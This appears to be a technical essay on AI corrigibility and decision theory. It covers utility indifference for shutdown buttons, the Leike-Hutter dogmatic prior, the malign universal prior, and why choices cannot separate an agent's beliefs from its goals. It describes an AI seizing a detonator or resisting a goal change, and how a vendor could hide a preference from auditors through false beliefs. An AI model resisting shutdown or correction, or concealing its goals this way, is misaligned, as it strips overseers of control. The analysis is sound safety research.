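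A single constant may not be enough. Suppose X is a coin landing heads, and someone the AI dislikes is going to bet on the coin. The AI's expected utilities for heads and tails might balance before it learns which side the person has backed, but not afterwards. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, sorts the possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X and gives each group its own constant. Let E₁ be the worlds in a group where X happens and E₀ those where it doesn't, and let U(E₁) and U(E₀) be the agent's average utilities for them. For a world *w* in E₁, the new utility is

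v(*w*) = u(*w*) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

and everywhere else it stays the same. The new average over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) = U(E₀), so the agent has nothing to gain from either result, whatever it learns beforehand. Armstrong doubts that humans could sort the worlds into these groups. He expects that the AI would be much better at it, but calls it potentially dangerous to leave the job to the AI.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) also gives a method that seems to avoid the averages. The method describes each world by a set of physical variables, one of which is whether X happens, and gives each X-world the utility of the world that differs only in that variable. Armstrong says this obviously produces indifference. It does if the other variables are independent of X, but independence is itself an assumption about probabilities. The method fails if the other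 variables include X's effects. For example, if X is a shutdown signal getting through, the matching world would be one in which the signal is blocked and the AI shuts down anyway.

#### Paying an agent to accept a new goal

The same correction matters when replacing an agent's goal. An agent normally has a reason to resist a new goal, because it will do less for the old one afterwards. Armstrong's 2015 paper proposes compensating the agent, and *Indifference and compensatory rewards* sets the compensation at what the agent expects under the old goal minus what it expects under the new one, both by its own valuation.

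Suppose the firm wants its purchasing agent to stop minimising cost and start minimising failed deliveries, with each failure counting as −1,000. The well-informed agent expects −85 under its present goal. Under the new goal it would buy from A and expect 0, so a correction of −85 leaves it indifferent to the change. But the misinformed agent expects −100 under its present goal. If the firm uses B's true failure rate to set the correction at −85, the misinformed agent expects to gain 15 from the change and has a reason to bring it about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, warn that designers must use the agent's model of the world for these calculations when it differs from the truth. So the firm has to know an agent's beliefs before it can replace the agent's goal without giving it a reason to interfere.

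### Acting on a belief the agent doesn't hold

Armstrong's original problem was how to keep control of an AI whose goals nobody fully understands. In the 2010 paper, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. A capable AI would plan to take control of the detonator first. An AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would probably skip that step, because a plan without it is simpler.

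Some people had suggested making such an AI believe that nobody would ever press its off button. Armstrong objects that "the button would never be pushed" is hard to define, and that giving a potential superintelligence a false belief could have unpredictable effects. In his alternative, the shutdown signal passes through a random process that very rarely blocks it. In worlds where the signal gets through, he gives the AI the utility it would have had if the process had blocked the signal. The AI knows that the signal will almost certainly get through, but it acts as if that were impossible. But it has no reason to protect the button, and might dismantle it for materials.

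The "false miracles" approach makes an agent care only about worlds in which some extremely unlikely event happens, by making its utility constant in all other worlds. *Utility vs Probability* treats this approach and utility indifference as special cases of scaling, in which multiplying by zero sends the odds to zero or infinity. One application of false miracles is Armstrong's question-answering Oracle, whose answers pass through a process with a tiny chance of erasing them. The Oracle cares only about the worlds where its answers are erased, so it has no reason to write answers that manipulate the people who read them.

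Armstrong and O'Rourke prove the general result. Let Z be an event whose probability no policy can change, which they call "unriggable". If an agent receives a constant *c* when Z happens and its ordinary reward R when it doesn't, its expected reward is

*c* · P(Z) + P(¬Z) · (expected R if Z doesn't happen)

The agent can influence only the part in brackets, and an agent certain that Z won't happen cares only about that part, so the two agents choose the same policy. If the purchasing agent had a constant utility whenever B would deliver, it would buy from A even at a price of 179. It would still correctly put B's failure rate at 5%, so checking its beliefs would not reveal anything wrong.

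The main example is a robot at a concert venue. It gives wristbands at the door to people it takes to be adults, and later serves drinks. Half of those attending are adults, and judging by looks whether someone is an adult gives the right answer two times out of three. The robot can also ask for identification. A human rechecks 1% of people at random and corrects any mistakes. The robot loses 1 point for each correction and each time it asks for identification. It gains 1 point each time it serves a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 each time it serves someone without. It would average about 0.50 points per person by giving wristbands only to people who look like adults, but it averages 0.99 by giving them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody.

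One fix is to count the robot's points only for people whom the human rechecks. The robot still knows that the human rechecks only 1% of people, but it acts as if the human rechecked everyone. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

#### Whether a changed goal is safer than a false belief

*Utility vs Probability* prefers changing the utility function partly because false beliefs may not be stable. A reader objects in the comments that the two changes always lead to the same behaviour, so one can't be safe while the other is dangerous. Armstrong first admits that he preferred to change utilities because every suggestion he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail. He then offers a better reason, which is that changing the probability of X requires consistent changes to the probabilities of many related events, such as "X and Y", whereas changing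 the utility leaves them alone. The reply is that multiplying the probability of every world where X happens by the same factor is a standard way to do this. It keeps the beliefs consistent and is equivalent to the change in utility.

The objection is correct for an agent whose choices depend only on its probabilities and utilities. But in practice, someone who slants an agent's beliefs will seldom multiply the probabilities of worlds so exactly. The misinformed purchasing agent has a false estimate of B's general failure rate. If the firm shows it several thousand of B's past deliveries, its estimate will fall towards 5% and it will switch to B. The agent that multiplies utility by 57/7 already accepts the 5% rate, so the records don't change its choice. For a belief to have the same lasting effect, the agent would have to believe that B is more likely to fail on *this* order than its record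 suggests, however good that record is.

Even a belief that no evidence can remove may stop affecting what an agent does. *JFK was not assassinated* describes an agent that gives zero probability to the assassination of President Kennedy. If it had run his security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. After the shooting, it suspects that someone has faked the evidence. But it gradually learns to expect that new evidence will also look as if Kennedy was shot, and it may finally conclude that an unrepeatable miracle killed him, by which point its predictions are almost the same as everyone else's. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem implies that an agent with true beliefs and a constant utility in every world where Kennedy was assassinated would change its behaviour in the same way after the shooting. So this instability is not a reason to prefer changing the goal over changing the belief.

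The essay gives a reason to choose the event carefully. An Oracle that acts as if nobody will read its answer should not also act as if the building had burned down, even though a fire could explain the lack of readers. This is why Armstrong's designs use noisy wires and quantum events. If pure chance determines whether the message gets through, the agent can assume that it won't without inferring anything about the past.

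Altered goals may not last either. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting its compensation for a change of goal, so it has no reason to preserve the compensation. *All the indifference designs* leaves open which designs an agent would keep if it had a button to remove them.

A designer can also change how an agent behaves without changing its goal or its learned beliefs. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an agent has a model of the world that it learns and a separate model that it plans with. The designer can delete or redirect parts of the planning model so that the agent acts as if certain events don't matter, even if its reward function and learned model are both exactly what the customer asked for. An auditor would therefore have to find out which model the agent plans with.

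### Many worlds and many observations

A reply to *Utility vs Probability* extends the argument from one event to any number of possible worlds, and to an agent that sees some evidence before it acts. There are *n* worlds, *m* outcomes and two actions, 1 and 0. The agent has a prior probability pᵢ for each world *i* and a utility for each outcome. The matrix M has a row for each world and a column for each outcome, and each entry is the outcome's probability in that world under action 1 minus its probability under action 0. Multiplying M by the list of utilities u gives Mu, whose entry (Mu)ᵢ is the expected utility of action 1 minus that of action 0 in world *i*.

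Now the agent observes something that had probability lᵢ of appearing in world *i*. By Bayes' rule, its new probability for world *i* is proportional to pᵢ · lᵢ. It therefore prefers action 1 if

Σᵢ lᵢ · pᵢ · (Mu)ᵢ > 0

The agent's beliefs and goal affect this sum only through the products pᵢ · (Mu)ᵢ. In the reply, p∗Mu denotes the list of these products. Two agents choose the same action after every possible observation if their lists are the same or differ only by a positive factor.

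Action 1 is buying from A, and the two worlds are "B would fail" and "B would deliver". The well-informed agent's list is (4, −19), and the misinformed agent's is (24, −14). The agent with true odds and the altered goal has (32.57, −19), which is 1.357 times the misinformed agent's list. Suppose B sends a confirmation that is twice as likely to appear if B would deliver as if B would fail. This halves the weight of the first entry relative to the second. The entries then sum to 12 − 14 = −2 for the misinformed agent and 16.29 − 19 = −2.71 for the agent with the altered goal, so both switch to B.

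The reply then asks when a new utility function can make up for a new prior. Suppose an agent has the prior p′, and we want it to act like an agent with prior p and utility u. Its new utility u′ has to satisfy

(Mu′)ᵢ = (pᵢ / p′ᵢ) · (Mu)ᵢ

in every world. This is impossible if p′ gives zero probability to a world that p allows and where the choice of action matters, because no utility can make an agent care about a world that it has ruled out. Otherwise, the question is whether some u′ solves all *n* equations at once.

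The reply says that one can always find u′ if M is right-invertible, meaning that a suitable choice of utilities can produce any list of *n* advantages. This requires *n* to be at most *m* − 1, because there are only *m* utilities to choose and adding the same constant to all of them changes no advantage. M therefore cannot be right-invertible when there are more worlds than outcomes. The reply's argument that M should be right-invertible in most practical cases is mistaken, because it relies on there being more worlds than outcomes.

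The supplier example only just meets this condition, with two worlds and three outcomes: paying 100 and receiving the goods, paying 80 and receiving them, and paying 80 and suffering a failed delivery. Utilities of −100, −80 and −751.43 solve the equations up to a positive factor. They describe an agent that knows B's true failure rate but puts the loss from a failed delivery at about 671 instead of 100. This goal is more natural than counting A's price eight times, but an agent with it matches the misinformed agent only at the current prices. If A raised its price to 112, the misinformed agent would switch to B, which it expects to cost 110, while the agent with the exaggerated loss would stay with A because it expects B to cost 113.57.

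In a third world, B's depot is on strike and B fails half the time. The three possible outcomes are the same as before. Whatever utilities the agent gives them, A's advantage during a strike is the average of its advantages in the other two worlds. With the ordinary goal, this is (80 − 20)/2 = 30. To imitate an agent that doubles the odds of a strike but keeps the relative odds of the other two worlds, the agent would need utilities that put A's advantages in the proportions 80, −20 and 60. No utilities for the three outcomes do this.

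The difficulty disappears if utility is state-dependent, meaning that it can depend on which world holds as well as on the outcome. In each world *i*, multiply the original utilities by pᵢ/p′ᵢ. The agent's product for that world is then

p′ᵢ · (pᵢ / p′ᵢ) · (Mu)ᵢ = pᵢ · (Mu)ᵢ

as required. This works for any number of worlds, as long as p′ doesn't rule out a world that p allows. It is Armstrong's scaling, applied to each world separately. In the example, the agent counts all costs double during a strike. A utility that varied with B's general failure rate could even imitate the misinformed agent's response to new delivery records, provided that the agent had some doubt about the rate to begin with. The same freedom prevents an observer from separating beliefs and goals by watching choices, although false beliefs cannot imitate every goal in return.

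A customer could try to rule out such disguises by requiring that the goal depend only on what the firm pays and receives. A goal that gives the same payment double weight during a strike would break this rule. But some legitimate goals also depend on the state of the world. For example, a firm may want a backup generator much more during a power cut. If the customer allows the goal to mention power cuts, they have to decide whether each such clause describes something they want or is a substitute for a belief that the vendor wanted the agent to act on.

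## Which goals false beliefs can imitate

The argument's second premise was that, for many other goals G′, some altered beliefs would make an agent with goal G act as an agent with goal G′ would. The number of such goals depends on whether the agent chooses once or many times, which of its beliefs someone can alter, and what evidence it sees afterwards.

### A single choice

An action is dominated if some other action, or a random mixture of actions, has a strictly higher expected utility in every state of the world. For a single choice, an action is best (or tied for best) under some belief if and only if it is undominated. *Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) calls this result the Wald-Pearce lemma, after Abraham Wald, who proved a related theorem in the 1940s, and the game theorist David Pearce, who published the lemma in 1984.

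Suppose the purchasing agent has two more options. Supplier C charges 120 and always delivers, as A does. A broker offers to place the order with B and arrange partial cover, which would cost the firm 95 in total if B delivers and 150 if B fails.

| Option | Cost if B would deliver | Cost if B would fail | Cheapest if the agent puts B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | above 20% |
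| B | 80 | 180 | below 20% |
| C | 120 | 120 | never |
| Broker | 95 | 150 | never |

A dominates C because it costs 20 less in both states. No belief about B would lead a cost-minimiser to buy from C.

The broker is a less obvious case. It costs less than A if B would deliver, and less than B if B would fail, so neither supplier alone dominates it. But an agent that ordered from B with probability 55% and otherwise from A would pay an average of 89 if B would deliver and 144 if B would fail, which is 6 less than the broker costs in each case.

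The belief that favours the broker most is a failure rate of 20%, at which A and B each cost 100 on average and the broker costs 106. The broker's smallest disadvantage under any belief is therefore 6, which is also the largest lead over the broker that a mixture can guarantee in every state. The proof Battigalli gives uses a theorem of von Neumann's, which implies that these two numbers are always equal. An action is best under some belief if the first number is zero and undominated if the second is zero, so each property implies the other. Battigalli assumes finitely many actions and states. The note *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends the result to compact sets of actions, such as all the order sizes between two limits.

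The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* states the lemma relative to a set of states that the agent considers possible. So far the states have differed only in whether B would deliver. If the agent also considers it possible that A would fail, with the same extra loss of 100, then A no longer dominates C. An agent that thinks A fails more than 20% of the time and B more than 40% will buy from C.

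A vendor who profits from C's sales therefore has to lie about both competitors. If the vendor lied only about A, the agent would choose B, since even the misinformed agent, which expects B to cost 110, would prefer B to C. So whether false beliefs can produce a given choice depends on which beliefs someone can alter. If any belief could be altered, no option would be dominated, because the agent might believe that turning C down would bankrupt the firm.

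### Many choices, with evidence in between

An agent that chooses repeatedly and learns between choices is harder to imitate. The reply to *Utility vs Probability* considers the case of two actions. If the two goals favour different actions in any possible world to which the imitated agent gives a positive probability, no change of prior will make the two policies match after every possible observation.

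This is because changing the prior only rescales the products of probability and advantage that determine the agent's policy, and can't turn a positive product negative. If B is the better choice in some world, a different prior can make the agent care more or less about that world, but it can't make A the better choice there. And some observation might reveal that the agent is in that world.

The agent with a hidden preference for A worth 25 fails this condition. If B would deliver, A is 20 worse than B for the cost-minimiser but 5 better for the agent that favours A. B could therefore expose the difference by proving in advance that it would deliver.

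A smaller preference is easier to disguise. Suppose the hidden preference is worth only 10. For this agent, A is worse by 10 if B would deliver and better by 90 if B would fail. For the cost-minimiser, the figures are 20 and 80, so the two goals favour the same action in each world. To find the matching prior, multiply each world's true probability by the ratio of the two advantages:

B would deliver: 0.95 × 10/20 = 0.475

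B would fail: 0.05 × 90/80 = 0.05625

Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a probability of failure of about 10.6%. A cost-minimiser with this prior makes the same choices as the agent with the small preference, whatever it learns about the order. Both buy from B at first and switch to A if they see a warning sign that is more than 2.1 times as likely to appear if B would fail as if B would deliver. A well-informed cost-minimiser would switch only if the sign were more than 4.75 times as likely.

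At the current prices, a false prior about B can exactly imitate any hidden preference for A worth less than 20, the difference between the two prices, but not a larger one. This suits a dishonest vendor quite well, because a moderate preference may be all the vendor wants.

#### Worlds that the agent can't tell apart

The reply mentions an exception but doesn't work out the details. Someone could get round the sign condition by using worlds that the agent can't tell apart, whatever it observes. Only the combined product for these worlds affects what the agent does, and changing the relative probabilities it assigns them can change the sign of that product.

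Suppose the agent believes that every order placed with B, delivered or not, has a 25% chance of causing the firm a loss of 100 that nobody will ever trace to the order. It knows that B fails 5% of the time. It expects B to cost 85 + 25 = 110, so it buys from A by a margin of 10, just like the agent whose hidden preference is worth 25. If B proves that it will deliver, the agent puts B's cost at 80 + 25 = 105 and still buys from A. The two agents also respond identically to changes in prices and in the cost of a failed delivery. None of the tests suggested so far would separate them, as long as the choice is between A and B. (If C were also available, the agent would need the same suspicion of C.)

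This disguise works because the firm's goal covers losses that the agent can't observe. If the goal covered only losses that the firm's accounts record and trace to particular orders, every order placed with B would provide evidence about the suspicion. But the agent would then ignore untraceable losses, some of which are real.

### How quickly evidence corrects a belief

The misinformed agent's belief about B is more ordinary, so it won't last long once the agent sees relevant evidence. Suppose the agent considers two possible failure rates for B, 30% and 5%. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between the two rates by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under them. A successful delivery multiplies the odds in favour of the 5% rate by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and a failure multiplies them by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth.

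Twenty deliveries with one failure therefore multiply the odds by about 55. A hundred deliveries with five failures multiply them by about 500 million. The agent switches to B once it gives the 5% hypothesis a probability above 40%, because its estimate of B's failure rate is then below 20%. If one delivery in twenty fails, it switches after roughly this many:

| Initial probability that B's rate is 5% | Deliveries before the agent switches to B |
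|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 |
| 1 in a million | 67 |
| 1 in a billion | 101 |
| 0 | never |

Making the agent a thousand times more stubborn gives the vendor only about 34 more deliveries. Certainty is different, because odds of zero stay zero whatever they are multiplied by. But the vendor would have to make the agent certain that B's failure rate is at least 20%, because if only 5% were ruled out, the agent could still settle on 6%. Such an agent is also easy to detect, because after 500 failures in 10,000 deliveries it would still forecast that at least a fifth of B's deliveries will fail.

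So a vendor who wants a false belief to last would do better to keep evidence from the agent than to make the agent certain. The table assumes the agent sees B's deliveries. If it learns about suppliers only by buying from them, it buys from A and B's record never grows. The agent could also distrust the record. If it thinks B's published figures would look equally good whether true or faked, they don't change its odds.

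### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how far false beliefs can imitate goals. It studies Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which gives a positive prior probability to every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. ("Computable" here includes any environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.) No computer could run AIXI, but it is a useful test case because it never rules out the truth, so nobody can blame its mistakes on unjustified certainty.

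A universal mixture is the overall forecast that AIXI gets by averaging all these environments, weighted by its prior. The theorem has the following conditions:

- Rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- The agent has finitely many possible actions and finitely many possible percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward.
- The weights that the agent puts on rewards at successive times have a finite sum.
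- π is any policy that a computer could calculate, ξ is any universal mixture, and ε is any number above zero.

Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which π's next action is the *only* best action in every history where the agent has followed π so far and the expected future reward from continuing to follow π, calculated with ξ, is greater than ε.

The proof builds an environment that behaves as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new mixture ξ′ gives this environment a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so nothing the agent sees changes their relative weight.

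Let π be "always buy from A" and let ε be 0.01. The agent then gives a probability of about 99% to the environment that punishes any other purchase, and about 1% to everything it would otherwise have believed. Deviating can earn a reward only in the second case, so it is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. If buying from A is worth 0.6, the agent buys from A, although nobody has altered its reward. It will keep doing so unless the value it expects from A falls to about 0.01.

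This covers many policies that are bad for the agent's own goal. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, a dogmatic prior can make it follow any policy for that long, even an uncomputable one, because a finite table can list the policy's actions in those steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a later version of the theorem, for deterministic policies, that also works for classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself.

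Leike and Hutter also prove a counterpart to the dominance result. Among all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the other. This makes precise the earlier point that nothing is dominated if beliefs are unrestricted.

The theorem has exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by the threat of hell, and in that case AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences. Dogmatic priors also fail in a class of environments where the agent can always get back to any situation from any other, provided that it looks further and further ahead as time goes on. The agent eventually does as well as possible there, because a dogmatic prior works only if the agent believes that a mistake might be permanent.

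#### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

One could object that nobody would have a prior like this, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. The prior comes from the choice of programming language. AIXI assigns a higher probability to environments with shorter programs, and a strange enough language can make a strange environment's program very short.

Excluding strange languages by requiring short translations to and from some ordinary language only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary language, as Leike and Hutter point out. Their bounds also suggest that the requirement would be a weak filter. With ε at 0.01, running ordinary programs in the dogmatic language takes at most 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the bound is the length of a description of π and ε plus some overhead that doesn't depend on them, and a policy such as "always buy from A" has a very short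 description.

I think the objection is strong if the prior arises by accident, since an accident is unlikely to produce a belief that so neatly protects one policy. It is much weaker if a vendor chose the prior, because a dishonest vendor would design such a belief on purpose.

The customer could force the agent to explore. In the example, one forced order from B with any ordinary result would rule out the environment that punishes deviations, and the agent would return to its other beliefs. But a commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* argues that forced exploration can't be relied on to make up for a bad prior, which may contain environments that the agent can't rule out during the learning period and that cause disaster later. For example, the agent might believe that only orders placed after the customer's trial period lead to disaster. The commenter adds that an agent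 with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced. Leike and Hutter mention a way to add exploration that doesn't depend on the prior, but it requires the agent to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Believing that one is in a simulation

A less artificial belief could have much the same effect. An agent might think it is in a simulation whose operators reward certain acts. Bostrom calls this "anthropic capture" and discusses it as a way to control an AI, which would behave as it thinks its simulators want.

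Suppose the purchasing agent gives probability *q* to being in a simulation where buying from A earns a reward worth *R* in saved costs. Apart from that reward, buying from A costs 15 more than buying from B, so the agent buys from A if *q* × *R* exceeds 15. If *q* is one in a million, a reward of just over 15 million is enough to make it choose A. If nothing could be worth more than 1,000 to the agent, *q* would have to be above 1.5%. An upper limit on utility therefore gives some protection against small probabilities of enormous rewards.

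Evidence about B doesn't help the agent tell whether it is in a simulation, because a good simulation looks just like the real world. This is another case of the exception for indistinguishable worlds, so a false belief about being in a simulation can imitate preferences that a false belief about B's reliability can't. This depends on the agent's goal, because an agent that cares only about what a particular firm outside any simulation pays has no use for a simulator's reward.

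In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) notes that an AI might also be built to discount simulation hypotheses, in which case it might have no interest in trading influence with distant AIs. He proposes changing the AI's values instead, so that it wants distant AIs to fill the universe with some object that takes few resources to make, such as a particular small data file. The AI can't build these objects itself, so it has a reason to serve the distant AIs' interests in return, even though the two sides never communicate and only predict each other's conduct. Belief in a simulation and this change in values can both give outsiders influence over the AI, but only the change in values would show up in an inspection of its goal.

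#### The universal prior

Anthropic capture requires someone to give the agent reason to suspect that it is in a simulation. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a standard, apparently neutral prior might already contain the problem, and Mark Xu explains his argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

The Solomonoff prior, often called the universal prior, predicts a sequence of data by considering every program that could print it. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight, and running time doesn't affect the weight. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life may evolve. The inhabitants might work out that somebody elsewhere is using this prior to make decisions, and that the prior includes the program that simulates their universe. They could then make their universe output accurate predictions, which would increase its weight, and falsify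 a prediction when an important decision depended on it.

Xu roughly estimates that a program for a suitable version of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, might need about 16 bytes: 6 for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern from which life could develop, and 2 for choosing a cell to read. He puts the plausible range for such universes at 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks describing the observations of someone making an important decision with this prior would take at least a million bytes. On these figures, the description of a universe with scheming inhabitants would be a small part of any program that fits the data.

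One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. Xu replies that the program doesn't need an instruction to cheat, because the inhabitants decide to cheat for their own reasons. A second objection is that it seems hard for the inhabitants to control whichever part of their universe the program prints. Christiano answers that honest programs have a similar difficulty, since picking out one person's typing from a simulation of our universe is complicated too. The program that simulates the inhabitants' universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well.

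Different groups of inhabitants might also want different things and cancel out each other's influence. Xu thinks one simple universe might dominate any given decision, or a hundred equally influential ones might each act with a probability of 1%, so that they would rarely interfere with each other.

The objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* seems more serious to me. No program can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants can't use it or exactly simulate anyone who does. The argument works only if they can understand the prior well enough to manipulate it without being able to calculate it. One reply to the essay is that such gaps are common, because algorithms of very different efficiency often solve the same problem. That makes the gap plausible in general, but doesn't show how precisely the inhabitants could predict a particular decision in another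 universe.

Nobody can settle this by experiment, and any agent people could build would use another prior or an approximation. The argument still matters to the second premise because it describes slanted beliefs that no vendor planted. If it is correct, a customer who chose both the goal and the most neutral-looking prior available could still get an agent that sometimes acts for someone else.

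### A more careful premise

The original premise didn't say how closely the conduct has to match, or for how long. A better version is:

2. For many other goals G′, some false beliefs would make an agent with goal G act as an agent with goal G′ would, in the situations where a customer is likely to observe it. The agent can keep these beliefs for as long as it meets little evidence against them.

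The goals that false beliefs can imitate differ in how distorted those beliefs must be. A vendor who wants A to win close contests needs only a slightly pessimistic estimate of B's reliability and an agent that rarely sees B deliver. A vendor who wants the firm to pay 120 for what A sells at 100 must also distort the agent's beliefs about A. To make a cost-minimiser pay far more than any supplier's failure could cost the firm, the vendor would have to give it a belief as strange as the dogmatic prior. An auditor who could read the agent's beliefs would be much more likely to notice such a belief than an estimate of 10.6%.

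## Why choices do not reveal goals and beliefs separately

An auditor who can read an agent's beliefs can look for strange ones, but an observer who sees only the agent's choices has to infer its beliefs and its goal together, and more than one pair will fit those choices. This is true even if the agent is perfectly rational and the observer knows what it would choose in every possible situation.

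### Savage's method

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that, given certain assumptions, a rational agent's choices can yield both its probabilities and its utilities, with neither known in advance. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the proof to two older results. Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti inferred a person's probabilities from the odds at which they would bet, assuming that money measures what the person wants. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between gambles, assuming that the odds were known.

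His idea works roughly like this for the purchasing agent. The observer offers the agent a bonus of 10 and lets it choose whether to receive the bonus if B would deliver this order or if a spinner stops on red. The observer then changes the size of the red area until the agent has no preference between the two conditions. If red then covers 70% of the spinner, the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that B would deliver. Once the observer has probabilities, they can use gambles on the spinner to measure how much the agent values other things.

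The misinformed agent, which thinks B fails 30% of the time, is indifferent at 70%. The agent that knows the true rate and secretly favours A is indifferent at 95%. So the spinner distinguishes these two. But consider the agent that knows the true rate and multiplies all its utilities by 57/7 in worlds where B would fail. A bonus paid if B would deliver is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to it. A bonus paid on a spinner with a red share *q* is worth

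*q* × (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 10 × 57/7) = *q* × 13.57

and the two are equal when *q* is 0.70. The spinner gives the same reading for this agent as for the misinformed one.

Armstrong's scaling result already implied that choices do not reveal goals and beliefs separately. Multiplying a state's probability by some factor and dividing the utilities in that state by the same factor leaves every choice unchanged, so no bet can distinguish the original agent from the rescaled one.

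Savage's axioms require the agent to rank prizes in the same order in every state. The agent with the multiplied utilities meets this requirement, because it prefers more money to less whether or not B would fail. But the axioms don't determine how much a prize matters in one state compared with another. Savage's theorem gives a single probability because it considers only utility functions that give a prize the same number in every state. In a later version by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, described in HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, each state starts with its own utility scale, and merging the scales requires a further assumption.

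So the probability is unique because we assume one scale for all states. This assumption is about the agent's goal, and the agent's choices can't confirm it.

#### Aumann's letter

Aumann described the difficulty in a 1971 letter to Savage, published as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In his example, a man loves his wife, who needs a dangerous operation. He can bet on her survival or on a coin toss, for the same prize. He may well prefer to bet on her survival even if he thinks her chances are no better than even, because he would hardly enjoy the money without her.

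Suppose he puts her chance of survival at 50%, and that $100 would be worth 10 to him if she lives and 2.5 if she dies. Betting on her survival is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and betting on her death is worth 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. An observer who assumes that money matters equally to him either way will read these as odds of 4 to 1 and conclude that he thinks she has an 80% chance. The error arises because the prize would be worth less to him if she died. The misery her death would cause him doesn't contribute to it, since he would suffer that whichever bet he took.

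Savage acknowledged the problem and answered that a consequence should include everything that matters to the person. He added that people should be willing to imagine any consequence together with any state, even one where the wife dies, medically speaking, and her husband still has her back in good health. This saves the theory in principle, but nobody can offer the husband that bet, so his answers about it would be evidence about his imagination as much as about his choices.

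Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use a hypothetical that is easier to imagine. They ask what the person would prefer if the states had stated probabilities, and require those preferences to be consistent with the person's actual preferences. If the man supposes that his wife has a 20% chance of surviving, a bet on her survival is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to him, and a bet on her death is worth 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. His indifference between the two bets shows that money is worth four times as much to him if she lives. Dividing the 4-to-1 odds from his real bets by four gives the odds he actually believes, which are even.

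The calculation works only if he reasons with the stated 20%. If he can't help hoping for better, the observer will get the wrong ratio and then the wrong belief. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) makes the related objection that the derived probability depends on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability, so it need not be unique. A system of axioms begun by Karni and Schmeidler does make it unique. In the later version, from *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person ranks both ordinary bets and lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, such as "she lives and I have $100". The two rankings must agree within each state.

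These methods drop the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, but they require sincere answers about situations that the person can't choose between. That requirement may be acceptable for a husband, but it is demanding for an agent whose supplier might have trained it to give reassuring answers.

### Jeffrey's theory

Savage's method also assumes that an observer can attach any prize to any event. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped this assumption. In his theory, acts, events and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent gives each one a probability P and a desirability des. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

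Here even a complete ranking of all propositions leaves a whole family of pairs. For suitable numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, one can replace P and des with

P′(X) = P(X) · (*c* · des(X) + *d*)

des′(X) = (*a* · des(X) + *b*) / (*c* · des(X) + *d*)

The numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are suitable if *ad* − *bc* is positive and *c* · des(X) + *d* is positive for every proposition that might be true and equals 1 for a proposition that is certain. Multiplying the two formulas gives P′(X) · des′(X) = P(X) · (*a* · des(X) + *b*), which adds up correctly when one combines mutually exclusive propositions. Because *ad* is greater than *bc*, des′ rises whenever des does, so the ranking stays the same.

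Take two equally likely events, one worth 1 and the other −1, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1:

| Proposition | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good event happens | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The bad event happens | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| One or the other happens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that thinks the events equally likely and equally important has the same preferences as one that thinks the good event more likely but cares more about avoiding the bad one. Other values of *c* between −1 and 1 also give these preferences. With *c* = 0.98, the agent is 99% sure of the good event and gives the bad one a value of −50. So in this example, all we can learn about the probabilities from the ranking is that neither event is certain.

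In Jeffrey's theory, this freedom disappears if the agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. In that case *c* · des(X) + *d* would be negative for some proposition unless *c* is zero, and if *c* is zero the probabilities stay as they were, so they are unique. A purchasing agent for a firm of ordinary size does not face unlimited gains and losses, so this result does not apply to it.

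#### Two sets of probabilities

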